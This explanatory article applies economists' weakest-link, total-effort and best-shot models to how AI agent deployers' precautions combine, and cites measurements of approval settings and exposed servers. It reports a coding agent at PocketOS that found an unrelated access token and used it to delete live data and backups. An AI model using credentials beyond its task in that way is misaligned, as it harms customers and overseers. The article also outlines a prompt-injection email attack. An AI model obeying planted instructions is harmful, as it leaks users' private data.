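# Weakest-Link, Total-Effort and Best-Shot Models of AI Agent Deployment

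## AI agents, their deployers and three ways of combining care

Weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot models describe how the precautions of separate parties combine to determine a group's safety. In the weakest-link model, the group is only as safe as its least careful member. In the total-effort model, safety depends on the sum of everyone's precautions, and in the best-shot model, it depends only on the strongest single effort. Economists first developed the models using examples such as flood defences and later applied them to computer systems, whose reliability often depends on many people who share no common authority. AI agents raise the same problem because each firm or person who runs one decides how much it may do and how closely to watch it, while other people bear some of the consequences.

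### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Usage still varies, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes agents in much the same way. It lists several kinds: assistants that can run code and connect to outside services, browsing agents that navigate the open web, coding agents that work inside a programmer's environment, and custom agents that firms build from development kits.

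Several parties are involved with any one agent. The developer is the company or group that trains the model. The deployer, which some writers call the "operator", is the person or organisation that sets the agent up, runs it and decides its permissions. Other companies supply the tools that the agent calls, and merchants or websites may deal with it. The Forum's brief separates users from the deployers who provide agents to them, but the two roles can overlap. A user who connects an agent to a work mailbox and chooses what it may open is deciding its permissions, and so is also a deployer.

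Care means costly precaution by a deployer. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual forms: running the agent in an isolated environment (a sandbox), giving it only the access its task requires, monitoring it for odd behaviour, keeping logs, and asking a human to confirm irreversible actions. These measures matter because defences inside the model are still immature. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The Forum's example is an email with hidden instructions that lead an agent to collect sensitive messages from its user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. Such an injection may do little damage through a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions, but a great deal through one that can reach the whole filesystem and the passwords stored there.

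Much of the burden of taking care is lost usefulness. The email attack needs an agent that can read messages from strangers, see private data and send mail out. A deployer can block it by removing any one of these abilities, but an email assistant that cannot send email is much less useful. Permissions that expire after each task hinder an agent that has to update a calendar every morning. Confirmation requests interrupt people, and some people click through them without reading, in which case the requests give no protection.

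### What one firm's permissions do to others

A firm might use a coding agent to maintain an online ordering system that its customers and suppliers also use. The firm could issue a separate, narrow credential for each job, but a single credential that opens everything saves the firm hours of work. If the agent then deletes the wrong records, the firm loses some business, but customers also lose their orders and suppliers their payments. The losses to customers and suppliers are an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The firm has little reason to count them when it weighs the saved hours against the risk, unless a contract, a court or its reputation forces it to. *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field, traces this view of insecure computers to Camp and Wolfram, who in 2000 compared them with air pollution. Someone who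 connects an insecure PC to the internet, like someone who burns coal, does not face the full cost of doing so.

A case similar to the ordering-system example occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company's coding agent (the development tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) hit a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. The agent found an access token elsewhere in the company's files and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and wiped live data along with the backups in the same volume. The last usable backup was three months old, so the rental firms lost their recent bookings. Mediafax's *Incident AI major* reports that customers turned up to collect cars while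 the firms could not open the records they needed.

Accounts of the recovery differ. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, whereas heise online describes PocketOS working from the old backup and filling large gaps from emails, payment records and calendars. Most of the story relies on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who puts much of the blame on Railway. He says that PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that nothing warned the company that the token could also delete production data. If so, PocketOS did not knowingly trade its customers' safety for convenience. There was still an externality, because the people waiting at the rental counters had no say over where the company kept its tokens.

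In a breach at the hosting company Vercel that month, an employee had granted broad access deliberately. The employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI office suite from Context.ai and, by Context.ai's account in The Hacker News (2026), granted it "Allow All" permissions. An attacker who had compromised Context.ai then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and reached some of Vercel's internal systems. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the intrusion compromised the credentials of a "limited subset of customers". Like the firm's all-purpose credential, the permission saved one person some trouble while putting strangers at risk, although a human attacker did the damage here rather than a malfunctioning agent.

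If the suppliers in the first example run their own agents, each with a credential to the shared ordering system, then a system that stays up and keeps its records intact is a public good. Every firm that uses it benefits, one firm's benefit leaves no less for the rest, and nobody can practically withhold it from a firm that was careless with its agent. Firms can therefore free ride, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. A supplier may skip the tedious work on credentials and rely on everybody else's caution. Whether it gains by doing so depends on whether the other firms' caution can make up for its neglect. Sometimes it can, but sometimes one neglected credential is enough to bring the system down.

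### From dykes to computer systems

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, separates the possibilities with the picture of a city wall. Suppose that the city's defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, to which every builder contributes. This is total effort. If the wall varies in height and the defence is only as good as its lowest point, the case is one of weakest link. Or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters, and that is best shot. Each picture corresponds to an aggregation rule, a function F that turns the care of each party, x₁, x₂ and so on, into a level of safety for the group:

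- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

The American economist Jack Hirshleifer set out these rules in 1983, before the economics of computer security developed. Economists then usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what people contributed. His best-known example is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore and the whole island floods once the sea comes over the lowest dyke. Later writers added other examples, such as a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship.

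Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that the island story overlooks an islander's option of building a dyke all the way round his own land, including the inland side. On a square island split between two owners, this costs him half as much again as a dyke of equal height along his shore alone, but his neighbour's neglect can no longer flood him. The objection leaves the mathematics of the minimum intact, but it means that the weakest-link rule applies only while a group's members cannot wall themselves off at a bearable price. A supplier that keeps an independent copy of its order records is protecting itself in much the same way.

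*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports laboratory experiments under all three rules. Subjects' behaviour strongly confirmed the theory when they moved in turn, but they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal when they had to choose simultaneously. This difference matters for deployers because they seldom see one another's settings before choosing their own.

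Much of the related work concerned military alliances, especially NATO, where the natural question is how rich and poor countries share a burden. Varian came to the subject through computers. In 2000 he looked at the market for anti-virus software, where, according to *Information Security Economics*, people spent less on protection than they logically should have. A typical virus of the time used the infected machine for a denial-of-service attack, which hurts the target far more than the machine's owner. His paper on the three rules first appeared in the proceedings of a 2003 conference on electronic commerce and again in a 2004 book on the economics of information security, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Because he had teams of programmers and system administrators in mind, he set aside differences of income and built the model on the cost of care,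 the value of reliability and the likelihood that the system fails, all of which one would also want to know about a deployer.

### Varian's notation

Varian calls the parties "agents", in the economist's sense of anyone who makes a choice, and their precautions "effort". With AI agents the party that chooses is the deployer, and effort is care. Deployer i takes care xᵢ, at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system operates safely. P(F) is the probability that it does. The expected private payoff of deployer i is

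P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Varian assumes that P rises with F and is concave, so each further unit of F adds less to the probability than the one before, just as the first lock on a door adds more security than the fifth.

For two deployers, the social payoff adds up everything that either of them gains or spends:

P(F)(v₁ + v₂) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂.

The two expressions show the externality. A deployer bears the full cost of its care, cᵢxᵢ, but receives only its own share, vᵢ, of the value that care creates.

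Two benchmarks follow. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. Write xᵢ* for deployer i's care in equilibrium and x₋ᵢ* for the care of all the others. Then, for every deployer i and every other level of care xᵢ that it might choose,

P(F(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ* ≥ P(F(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

The social optimum is the set of levels of care that maximises total benefits minus total costs, P(F)(v₁ + … + vₙ) − (c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ). An equilibrium is the predicted behaviour of self-interested deployers without coordination, and it may fall well short of the optimum. The size of the shortfall depends on F, and Varian also used the model to compare fines and liability rules that might close it.

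The notation combines sandboxes, logs, permissions and human approval into one number per deployer, although a firm may be strict about one and careless about another. It also treats failure as all or nothing. These simplifications are acceptable for the question of whose care matters.

### Three deployers

A numerical example makes the rules easier to compare. Let

P(F) = 1 − e^(−F).

With no care the system is certain to fail, and each increase in F of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the remaining chance of failure. Three deployers, A, B and C, each value safe operation at 1, but a unit of care costs A 0.05, B 0.2 and C 0.5. A might be a large company with security staff and tested sandboxes, while C could be a small shop whose owner has to stop other work whenever the agent asks for approval. The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

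Consider each deployer on its own, running a system that nobody else can affect, so that F is simply its own x. Its payoff is v(1 − e^(−x)) − cx. One more unit of care is worth ve^(−x) at the margin and costs c, so the deployer keeps adding care until ve^(−x) = c. Solving for x gives

x = ln(v/c).

A deployer takes no care if c, the cost of a unit of care, is at least v, its gain from safety. Its choice depends only on the benefit-cost ratio, v/c.

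| Deployer | Unit cost c | Benefit-cost ratio v/c | Care chosen alone, ln(v/c) | Probability of safe operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 20 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

C is rational to accept an even chance of failure because, at its costs, more care would lose it money. But suppose C has a customer who also values safe operation at 1 and can do nothing to bring it about. The social optimum now counts both values, so care should rise from the 0.69 that C chooses on its own to ln(2/0.5) = 1.39, which raises the probability of safe operation to 0.75. The customer would gain 0.25 from the change and C would lose about 0.10.

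The three deployers now each have an agent with credentials to the shared ordering system, and we assume for now that each takes the care it would take alone. If their care adds up, F is 5.30 and the system operates safely with a probability of 0.995. If only the highest level of care counts, the probability is 0.95, and if only the lowest counts, it is 0.50. The chance of failure therefore ranges from one in 200 to one in two with the same firms and precautions.

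These probabilities apply to fixed levels of care, but real deployers may each raise or cut their own care once they take account of the others. Even so, an insurer or regulator with a limited budget can use the example to see whose extra care would change the probability of a given harm. If the harm depends on the lowest level of care, another unit from A costs only 0.05 but does not change the probability. The insurer or regulator would need to persuade C to take more care, even though care costs C ten times as much.

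## How much care deployers take, and how widely it varies

Since 2025, developers, academics and security companies have measured several parts of deployers' care, but nobody has measured real deployers on a single scale like the x of A, B and C. A developer can see from its own records how often people let its agent act without asking for approval. Anyone with a scanner can count the agents and tools that accept requests from strangers over the internet. Isolation is harder to observe, because a sandbox leaves few traces outside the machine it runs on.

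### Settings and attention

The Frontier Model Forum's list of precautions includes isolation, narrow permissions, monitoring and approval. The first two work even when no one is paying attention, but monitoring and approval depend on someone who looks at what the agent is doing and can stop it. Two deployers with identical approval settings can therefore take very different amounts of care.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who tire of these requests have two alternatives. They can run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability and no longer isolates the agent once a task requires network access. Or they can turn off all permission requests, which takes no upkeep but gives no protection.

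### How people supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on these choices, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 prior Claude Code sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 prior sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing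 too much. Frequent interruption is therefore weak evidence that the user would catch a dangerous command in time.

Automatic approval may remove less protection than it seems to, because users accept 93% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so we can't tell from this figure how many people approve without reading. Still, a record of human approval is not good evidence that the human considered the action. In separate research on coding sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about execution, such as which commands to run.

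Some products now use a second AI model to approve an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model checks risky actions against what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission requests, and arguably a step backwards for people who read each one carefully. If both groups adopted it, the least careful deployers would take more care and more careful ones would take less. Cursor has a similar mode, in which only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

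Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, or single actions such as a database query, that its customers' agents made through its public programming interface. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Human involvement was rarer in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications and sometimes classified calls as involving a human when none was involved, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

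These are percentages of actions, which makes them hard to use in models whose parties are deployers. A coding agent that makes thousands of small edits affects them far more than a shop's agent that sends ten emails a day. The 20% of calls without an apparent safeguard could come from a few busy customers or from many small ones.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the deployer's other precautions. PocketOS could not simply reverse its agent's deletion because the recent backups were in the same volume, which would not have been clear from the tool call alone.

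Averages also don't show how long the longest unsupervised runs are. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

### What products and surveys reveal

Many deployers use whatever protection comes with their product. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. When an entry is empty, deployers cannot check for that control before buying, though the product may still have it.

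The entries on particular controls are just as uneven. The researchers found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for 9 of the 30 products and a way to pause or stop the agent for 20. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify customers when they reach a usage limit. Command-line agents such as Claude Code prompt the user before sensitive operations like file edits, whereas browser agents, which work with less supervision, tend to do so only before steps such as logins and payments.

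Platforms that let businesses build their own agents mostly leave the choice of precautions to the customer. Of 13 such platforms, seven describe optional guardrails but no sandboxing. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically when a record changes can run in the background without it. Two firms using the same platform may therefore take very different precautions, and the platform's documentation will not show what each firm does.

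Surveys could fill this gap, but one of the larger ones measured adoption rather than controls. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, according to Staufer and colleagues. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2025 and found, according to Anthropic's summary, that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by humans. This fits the 73% in Anthropic's data, though people who build agents professionally are probably more careful than the average agent owner.

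Surveys by security vendors deserve even less weight, because a company that sells monitoring for agents benefits from a finding that few firms have it. Most internet scans involve the same commercial interest, but unlike with a survey, someone else can repeat the scan.

### Personal agents open to the internet

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can work with its owner's email, calendar and smart-home devices, became popular in late January 2026. It is meant to run on the owner's machine, and by default its control panel answers only requests from that machine. The documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a scan in which Censys, a company that maps the internet, found thousands of owners who had put the panel online directly.

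"Exposed" in these counts means that the panel, or the program behind it, responds to a stranger's request, even if the stranger can't use the agent. Most of the panels that Censys reached still required an access token to show anything or accept instructions.

Other counts include one by the security company Bitsight, which Cruz gives in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports the first count by SecurityScorecard, another security company. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a blog post whose author also queried Censys' data, gives SecurityScorecard's later peak. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites a much larger number. The latest figure comes from ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026)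 and needs caution because the piece is a machine-written summary of an Axios story.

| Who counted | When in 2026 | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Web pages with the control panel's title |
| Bitsight, in Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Instances observed during the whole period |
| SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Early in the year | 40,214 | Instances on 28,663 internet addresses |
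| SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts | February | 135,000 | Instances identified from the way they respond |
| Censys data, in CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Live instances on four network ports |
| Checks relayed in *ASTELD* | Late March | Over 500,000 | "Internet-facing" instances |
| Censys, in ClawBeat | October | Over 54,000 | Exposed control panels |

The two figures for late March differ by a factor of about eight. CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with the 63,070 in Censys' data and infers that many owners cleaned up after the publicity, but those numbers come from two companies' scanners. The figures from Censys' data roughly tripled between January and March, although the January search looked for page titles and the March one for other signs of the software. The counts support the claim that tens of thousands of owners left a panel reachable, but they are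 weak evidence of whether the number was rising or falling that spring.

Estimates of how many deployments are easy to attack disagree even more. SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable. *ASTELD* found more than 15,000 that were directly exploitable through known flaws, which would be about 3% of half a million deployments. "Vulnerable" is a looser standard than "directly exploitable", so it yields a higher share.

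ClawBeat's summary also covers software updates, another routine precaution. It lists nearly 114,000 internet-facing installations of n8n, a workflow automation platform that people also use to build agents. Roughly 77,000 of them, or two in three, were running versions with critical vulnerabilities.

### Tool servers without authentication

An agent often reaches a database, mailbox or command line through a separate program called a tool server. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Its first version did not require authentication, so a server could accept requests without checking who sent them. A firm that puts an MCP server in front of its own records for its own agent is acting as a deployer, because the server determines what the agent, and perhaps anyone else, can do with those records.

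For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate addresses collected from two search engines for internet-connected devices. Of the 7,973 that gave a valid reply, 40.55% made their tools available to anyone, 29.00% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant limited access.

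The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses. Servers that used authentication were not necessarily set up with care either, since all 119 OAuth servers that the team could test fully had at least one flaw.

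In a later scan, reported in *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, tested 414 of them and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a token or key, so the comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' data is about 70% (40.55% with no authentication plus 29.00% with tokens or keys). The remaining gap may come from the choice of servers, since Padilla drew on eleven sources, including registries where developers list their own projects.

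Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services, on 8,758 addresses, that completed the MCP handshake between 24 and 28 April 2026. Of these, 687 advertised tools for controlling the underlying system, such as running commands or managing processes. Censys read the lists of tools but didn't try any, so it could not tell how many of the services would have carried out a request. By 6 May its count had passed 21,000, but the scanner had been running for less than two weeks, so some of that growth came from its wider coverage.

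The cloud-security company Wiz did call some of the tools. In *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, Wiz estimates that about 70% of exposed servers list all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% return real data, and about 10% give access to a sensitive system behind the server. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Wiz did not test tools that write or delete, because doing so might have caused damage. It also notes that some operators allow anonymous access on purpose, for example to share public information.

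Two smaller scans found almost no protection, but neither gives a rate for servers in general. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the company Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools without authentication. TrendAI's *MCP Security* counts 492 servers with neither authentication nor encryption, but does not count the servers that had protection.

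### Why the careless end is hard to measure

Scans miss any agent that does not accept connections from outside. The coding agent at PocketOS ran inside the company's development environment, and the permissions that mattered at Vercel belonged to an employee's work account, so neither would have appeared in the table above. Padilla notes that an MCP server on a user's machine runs with that user's identity and can reach local files, but remote scanners cannot detect it. If an owner closes OpenClaw's port, the agent also drops out of the count, even if it keeps all its permissions.

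The counts include some deployments that present little danger. Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that offered what looked like passwords and keys for a company's live systems. It was probably a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. Elsewhere, 177 services shared a single address. Many open servers will be weekend projects that give access to nothing valuable. Their owners have a low v in Varian's terms, so it is rational for them to spend little on protection. These owners belong in the calculation only if someone can use their machines to harm others.

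The timing of scans also introduces error. Padilla found that 41.6% of the 464 servers in one round of scanning had gone by the next, about three days later. Some owners may have fixed a problem and others finished an experiment. A single scan therefore misses some servers, while adding up several scans counts many that were never online at the same time.

A scanner's settings can also affect the results. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found use the original 2024 version of MCP, while Censys reports that 89.4% of the services it found use the March 2025 version. The two companies may have reached different servers. But a scanner proposes a version when it connects, and the server then replies with one, so the versions the scanners proposed may partly explain the difference.

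User reports cover some of the private machines that scans miss. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) identifies 521 instances of known types of software weakness in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Access problems, such as overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, and exposure of data or interfaces another 18.4%. These figures cover only problems that someone noticed and reported, and the least careful owners probably have not noticed theirs. Surveys have a similar bias, since they reach organisations with someone to answer the questions and miss hobbyists.

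### From the measurements to a distribution

For a harm that follows the total-effort rule, the relevant measure is the average care per deployer. The nearest figure is Anthropic's 80%, the share of its customers' agent actions that have some safeguard. That figure covers only one developer's customers, averages over actions rather than deployers, and doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are. It suggests that a typical agent action takes place under some precaution, but any number for the average deployer's care would be a guess.

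The spread is wide on every measure. The servers Zhou and colleagues studied range from open access to individual logins, with at least 29% in each group, and experienced Claude Code users are split between sessions with and without automatic approval. It is less clear how these measures combine, because none of these studies follows one deployer across several precautions. A firm that approves everything automatically may do so because its agent runs in a tight sandbox, or because nobody there thinks about security. Overall care varies less than any single measure suggests if most firms make up for one missing precaution with another, and more if the same firms neglect them all.

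For the minimum, one case is enough. The customer database that Zhou and colleagues found shows that the lowest level of care among deployers with something to lose is close to zero. In practice, however, what matters is the minimum within a particular group, such as the firms that share an ordering system, and this depends on the size of the group. If a share p of all deployers is careless and a group consists of n deployers picked at random, the probability that it contains at least one careless member is

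1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Wiz's figures give a rough value for p. About one in six of the cloud environments in its data that use MCP exposes at least one server, and about one in ten exposed servers gives access to a sensitive system. If no environment had more than one exposed server, p would be about 1/60. The chance of including at least one careless member would then be 5% for a group of three, 15% for a group of ten, and 81% for a group of 100. The expected average level of care would be the same in all three groups.

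The formula holds for groups drawn at random. Firms that copy settings from one another, however, tend to be careless together, so a real group is more likely to have no careless member than the formula implies. The owner of a shared system can also lower p by checking firms before giving their agents credentials.

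## Weakest link: harms set by the least careful deployer

Under the weakest-link rule, F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), any care above the lowest level in the group costs a firm money and protects nobody. The more careful firms therefore have reason to cut back. The earlier calculation left out this incentive because it treated levels of care as fixed.

### Matching the lowest level of care

Take A, B and C again. Each values safe operation at 1, and a unit of care costs them 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Pick one of them, deployer i, and write m for the lowest level of care among the other two. Any care that i takes above m is wasted. Below m, deployer i sets the minimum by itself, so it adds care up to the level it would choose alone, which is x̄ᵢ = ln(vᵢ/cᵢ). Its best response to the others is therefore

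min(m, x̄ᵢ).

Each deployer matches the lowest level of care among the others, up to its own limit, which is 3.00 for A, 1.61 for B and 0.69 for C.

In equilibrium all three firms must take the same care, and the common level cannot exceed any firm's limit. Any common level from 0 to 0.69 is therefore an equilibrium. Suppose all three are at 0.4, where a small increase in F is worth 0.67 per unit to each of them. More care would cost A only 0.05 per unit, but A cannot raise F unless B and C also take more care. No firm gains by cutting back either, since even C would save only 0.5 per unit and lose 0.67. The group can therefore stay at 0.4 indefinitely, although all three would be better off at 0.69. It can also stay at zero, where each firm neglects its agent because the others do.

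Deployers stop matching each other above 0.69. At a common level of 0.8, for example, another unit is worth only 0.45 to C, so C drops back to 0.69 and the others follow. This is why the deployer with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines the best equilibrium. Varian considers that equilibrium the likely outcome, since every party prefers it to the other equilibria in the range.

The argument is stronger when deployers choose in turn and can see earlier choices. A knows that B and C will match it up to their limits, so A has no reason to choose less than 0.69. It also has no reason to choose more, because C will go no higher. Varian shows that only the best of the simultaneous equilibria then remains. Firms might get the same benefit by publishing their agents' settings before their partners decide, provided the partners believe them.

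Matching also makes it harder for an outsider to judge a firm. When A and B lower their care to C's level from what each would choose alone, A saves 0.12, B saves 0.18, and the system is as safe as before. An auditor visiting A would find a large security budget and lax settings. A may be indifferent to safety, or it may have noticed C's level of care and matched it.

### Why unequal deployers fall short

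At the social optimum everyone also takes the same care, because uneven care wastes money. The group therefore chooses one level x to maximise

P(x)(v₁ + … + vₙ) − x(c₁ + … + cₙ).

The three deployers' values add up to 3 and their costs to 0.75. Another unit of care by everybody is worth 3e^(−x) and costs 0.75, so the best level of care is x = ln(3/0.75) = 1.39.

| | No care | Best equilibrium | Social optimum |
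|---|---|---|---|
| Care taken by each | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Probability of safe operation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A's payoff | 0 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| B's payoff | 0 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| C's payoff | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Total payoff | 0 | 0.98 | 1.21 |

Moving from the best equilibrium to the optimum lowers C's payoff by about 0.10 and raises A and B's combined payoff by 0.33. A and B could therefore pay C to take more care and still come out ahead, but only if they can check that C does so. Even at the optimum, the system fails one time in four, because all three firms must pay for every increase in safety.

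Identical deployers don't have this problem. If each has the same v and c, the group's optimum requires nvP′(x) = nc, where P′(x) is the gain in safety from another unit of care. The number of deployers cancels out, leaving vP′(x) = c, the same condition each deployer applies to itself. When all of them increase care together, each pays 1/n of the cost and receives 1/n of the benefit. The best equilibrium is therefore optimal for a group of any size, though the group may still get stuck at a worse one. This counts only the deployers' own losses. If customers also suffer when the system fails, the optimum rises and even identical deployers take too little care.

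In this example, the deployers have different unit costs but all value safety at 1. The probability of safe operation is one minus the highest unit cost in the best equilibrium, which is 0.50 for A, B and C, and one minus the average unit cost at the optimum, which is 0.75.

Suppose a fourth firm, D, joins with a unit cost of 0.9. Safety in the best equilibrium falls to 0.10, while the optimum for the four falls only to 0.59. Varian concludes that, in general, weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, since a larger random group tends to include someone with a higher cost. D's arrival also cuts the total payoff in the best equilibrium from 0.98 to 0.23, even counting D's own benefit. The other three would be better off excluding D, or limiting its access so that its failure cannot cause theirs.

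Some deployers can also limit how much a failure harms them. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang's *Secure or Insure?* adds "self-insurance" to the model, meaning measures such as backups that reduce a party's own loss without making an attack less likely to succeed. Each party chooses a level of protection and a level of self-insurance, both between 0 and 1. Protection is only as effective as the lowest level chosen in the group, while self-insurance works whatever the others do.

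Suppose a deployer expects to lose 1 from an attack if it does nothing, full protection costs 0.3, and full self-insurance costs 0.5. Full protection is cheaper, but it prevents the loss only if everyone else provides it too. If the lowest protection among the others is 0.5, matching it costs 0.15 and leaves an expected loss of 0.5, for a total of 0.65. Self-insurance is cheaper until the others' minimum reaches about 0.71. A deployer with full self-insurance has no reason to pay for protection, so it lowers the minimum to zero and pushes the others towards self-insurance too. Self-insurance through backups may also spare customers from losing records, but it doesn't help people whose private data an attacker has copied.

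### Minimum-effort games in the laboratory

Whether people reach the best equilibrium is an empirical question, which economists study with minimum-effort games. Each player privately picks a level of effort and receives a reward that depends on the lowest effort in the group, less the cost of their own. The classic experiments are those of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. An adaptation for language models, by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, has ten players and efforts from 0 to 10, and pays each player

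2 × (lowest effort) − (own effort).

If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10. If everyone chooses 0, each earns nothing, yet nobody can do better by changing alone.

Kumar and colleagues summarise earlier experiments as showing that human groups converge on low effort, averaging about 3 to 4, within five to ten rounds. They don't give the scale for that average, and scales differ between experiments, so the tendency towards low effort is more reliable than the number.

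Equilibrium analysis alone does not predict this drift, because high effort and low effort are both equilibria. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) models players who adapt over repeated rounds. According to him, the results appear to come from strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will choose.

A short calculation shows how much confidence high effort requires. Suppose that players choose either 10 or 0, and that each of the others independently chooses 10 with probability r. A player who chooses 10 earns 10 if all the others do the same and loses 10 if anyone does not. The gamble is worthwhile only if

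rⁿ⁻¹ > 1/2.

With two players, r has to exceed 0.5, but the threshold rises to 0.93 with ten players and 0.993 with 100. It also rises with the cost of effort. This agrees with experiments, which have typically found that coordination is harder in larger groups and when effort costs more. A firm that shares a system with 99 others may therefore be right to doubt that the best equilibrium will come about, even if every firm would prefer it.

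Economists disagree about how common such failures are. Some influential early experiments suggested they were frequent, but a later assessment of the evidence concluded that they are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Unlike people who play repeated rounds and see the results, deployers may learn how careless the least careful firm was only after an incident, if at all.

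Free riding should matter less here than under other rules. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* sets out the prediction that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This is because a player who cuts effort below the minimum under the weakest-link rule lowers the outcome for everyone, including itself. The subjects followed the theory most closely when they moved in turn, which is consistent with Varian's result for sequential choices. So persuading careful deployers not to exploit one another is a smaller problem than giving them grounds for confidence, or raising the care of a firm like C.

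### Language models in the same game

In 2026 two groups of researchers had language models play games in which they chose how much effort to make. That choice differs from a deployer's decision about sandboxing. The results are most relevant where agents from several firms work together and each decides how thoroughly to check its part.

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, over five rounds with 50 simulations per model. The weakest-link game was the easiest of their six, with 64% of play near the best outcome for the group, compared with 0.5% in a game about restraint in using a shared resource. All the players in a simulation ran the same model, which may have helped because copies of one model tend to reason alike.

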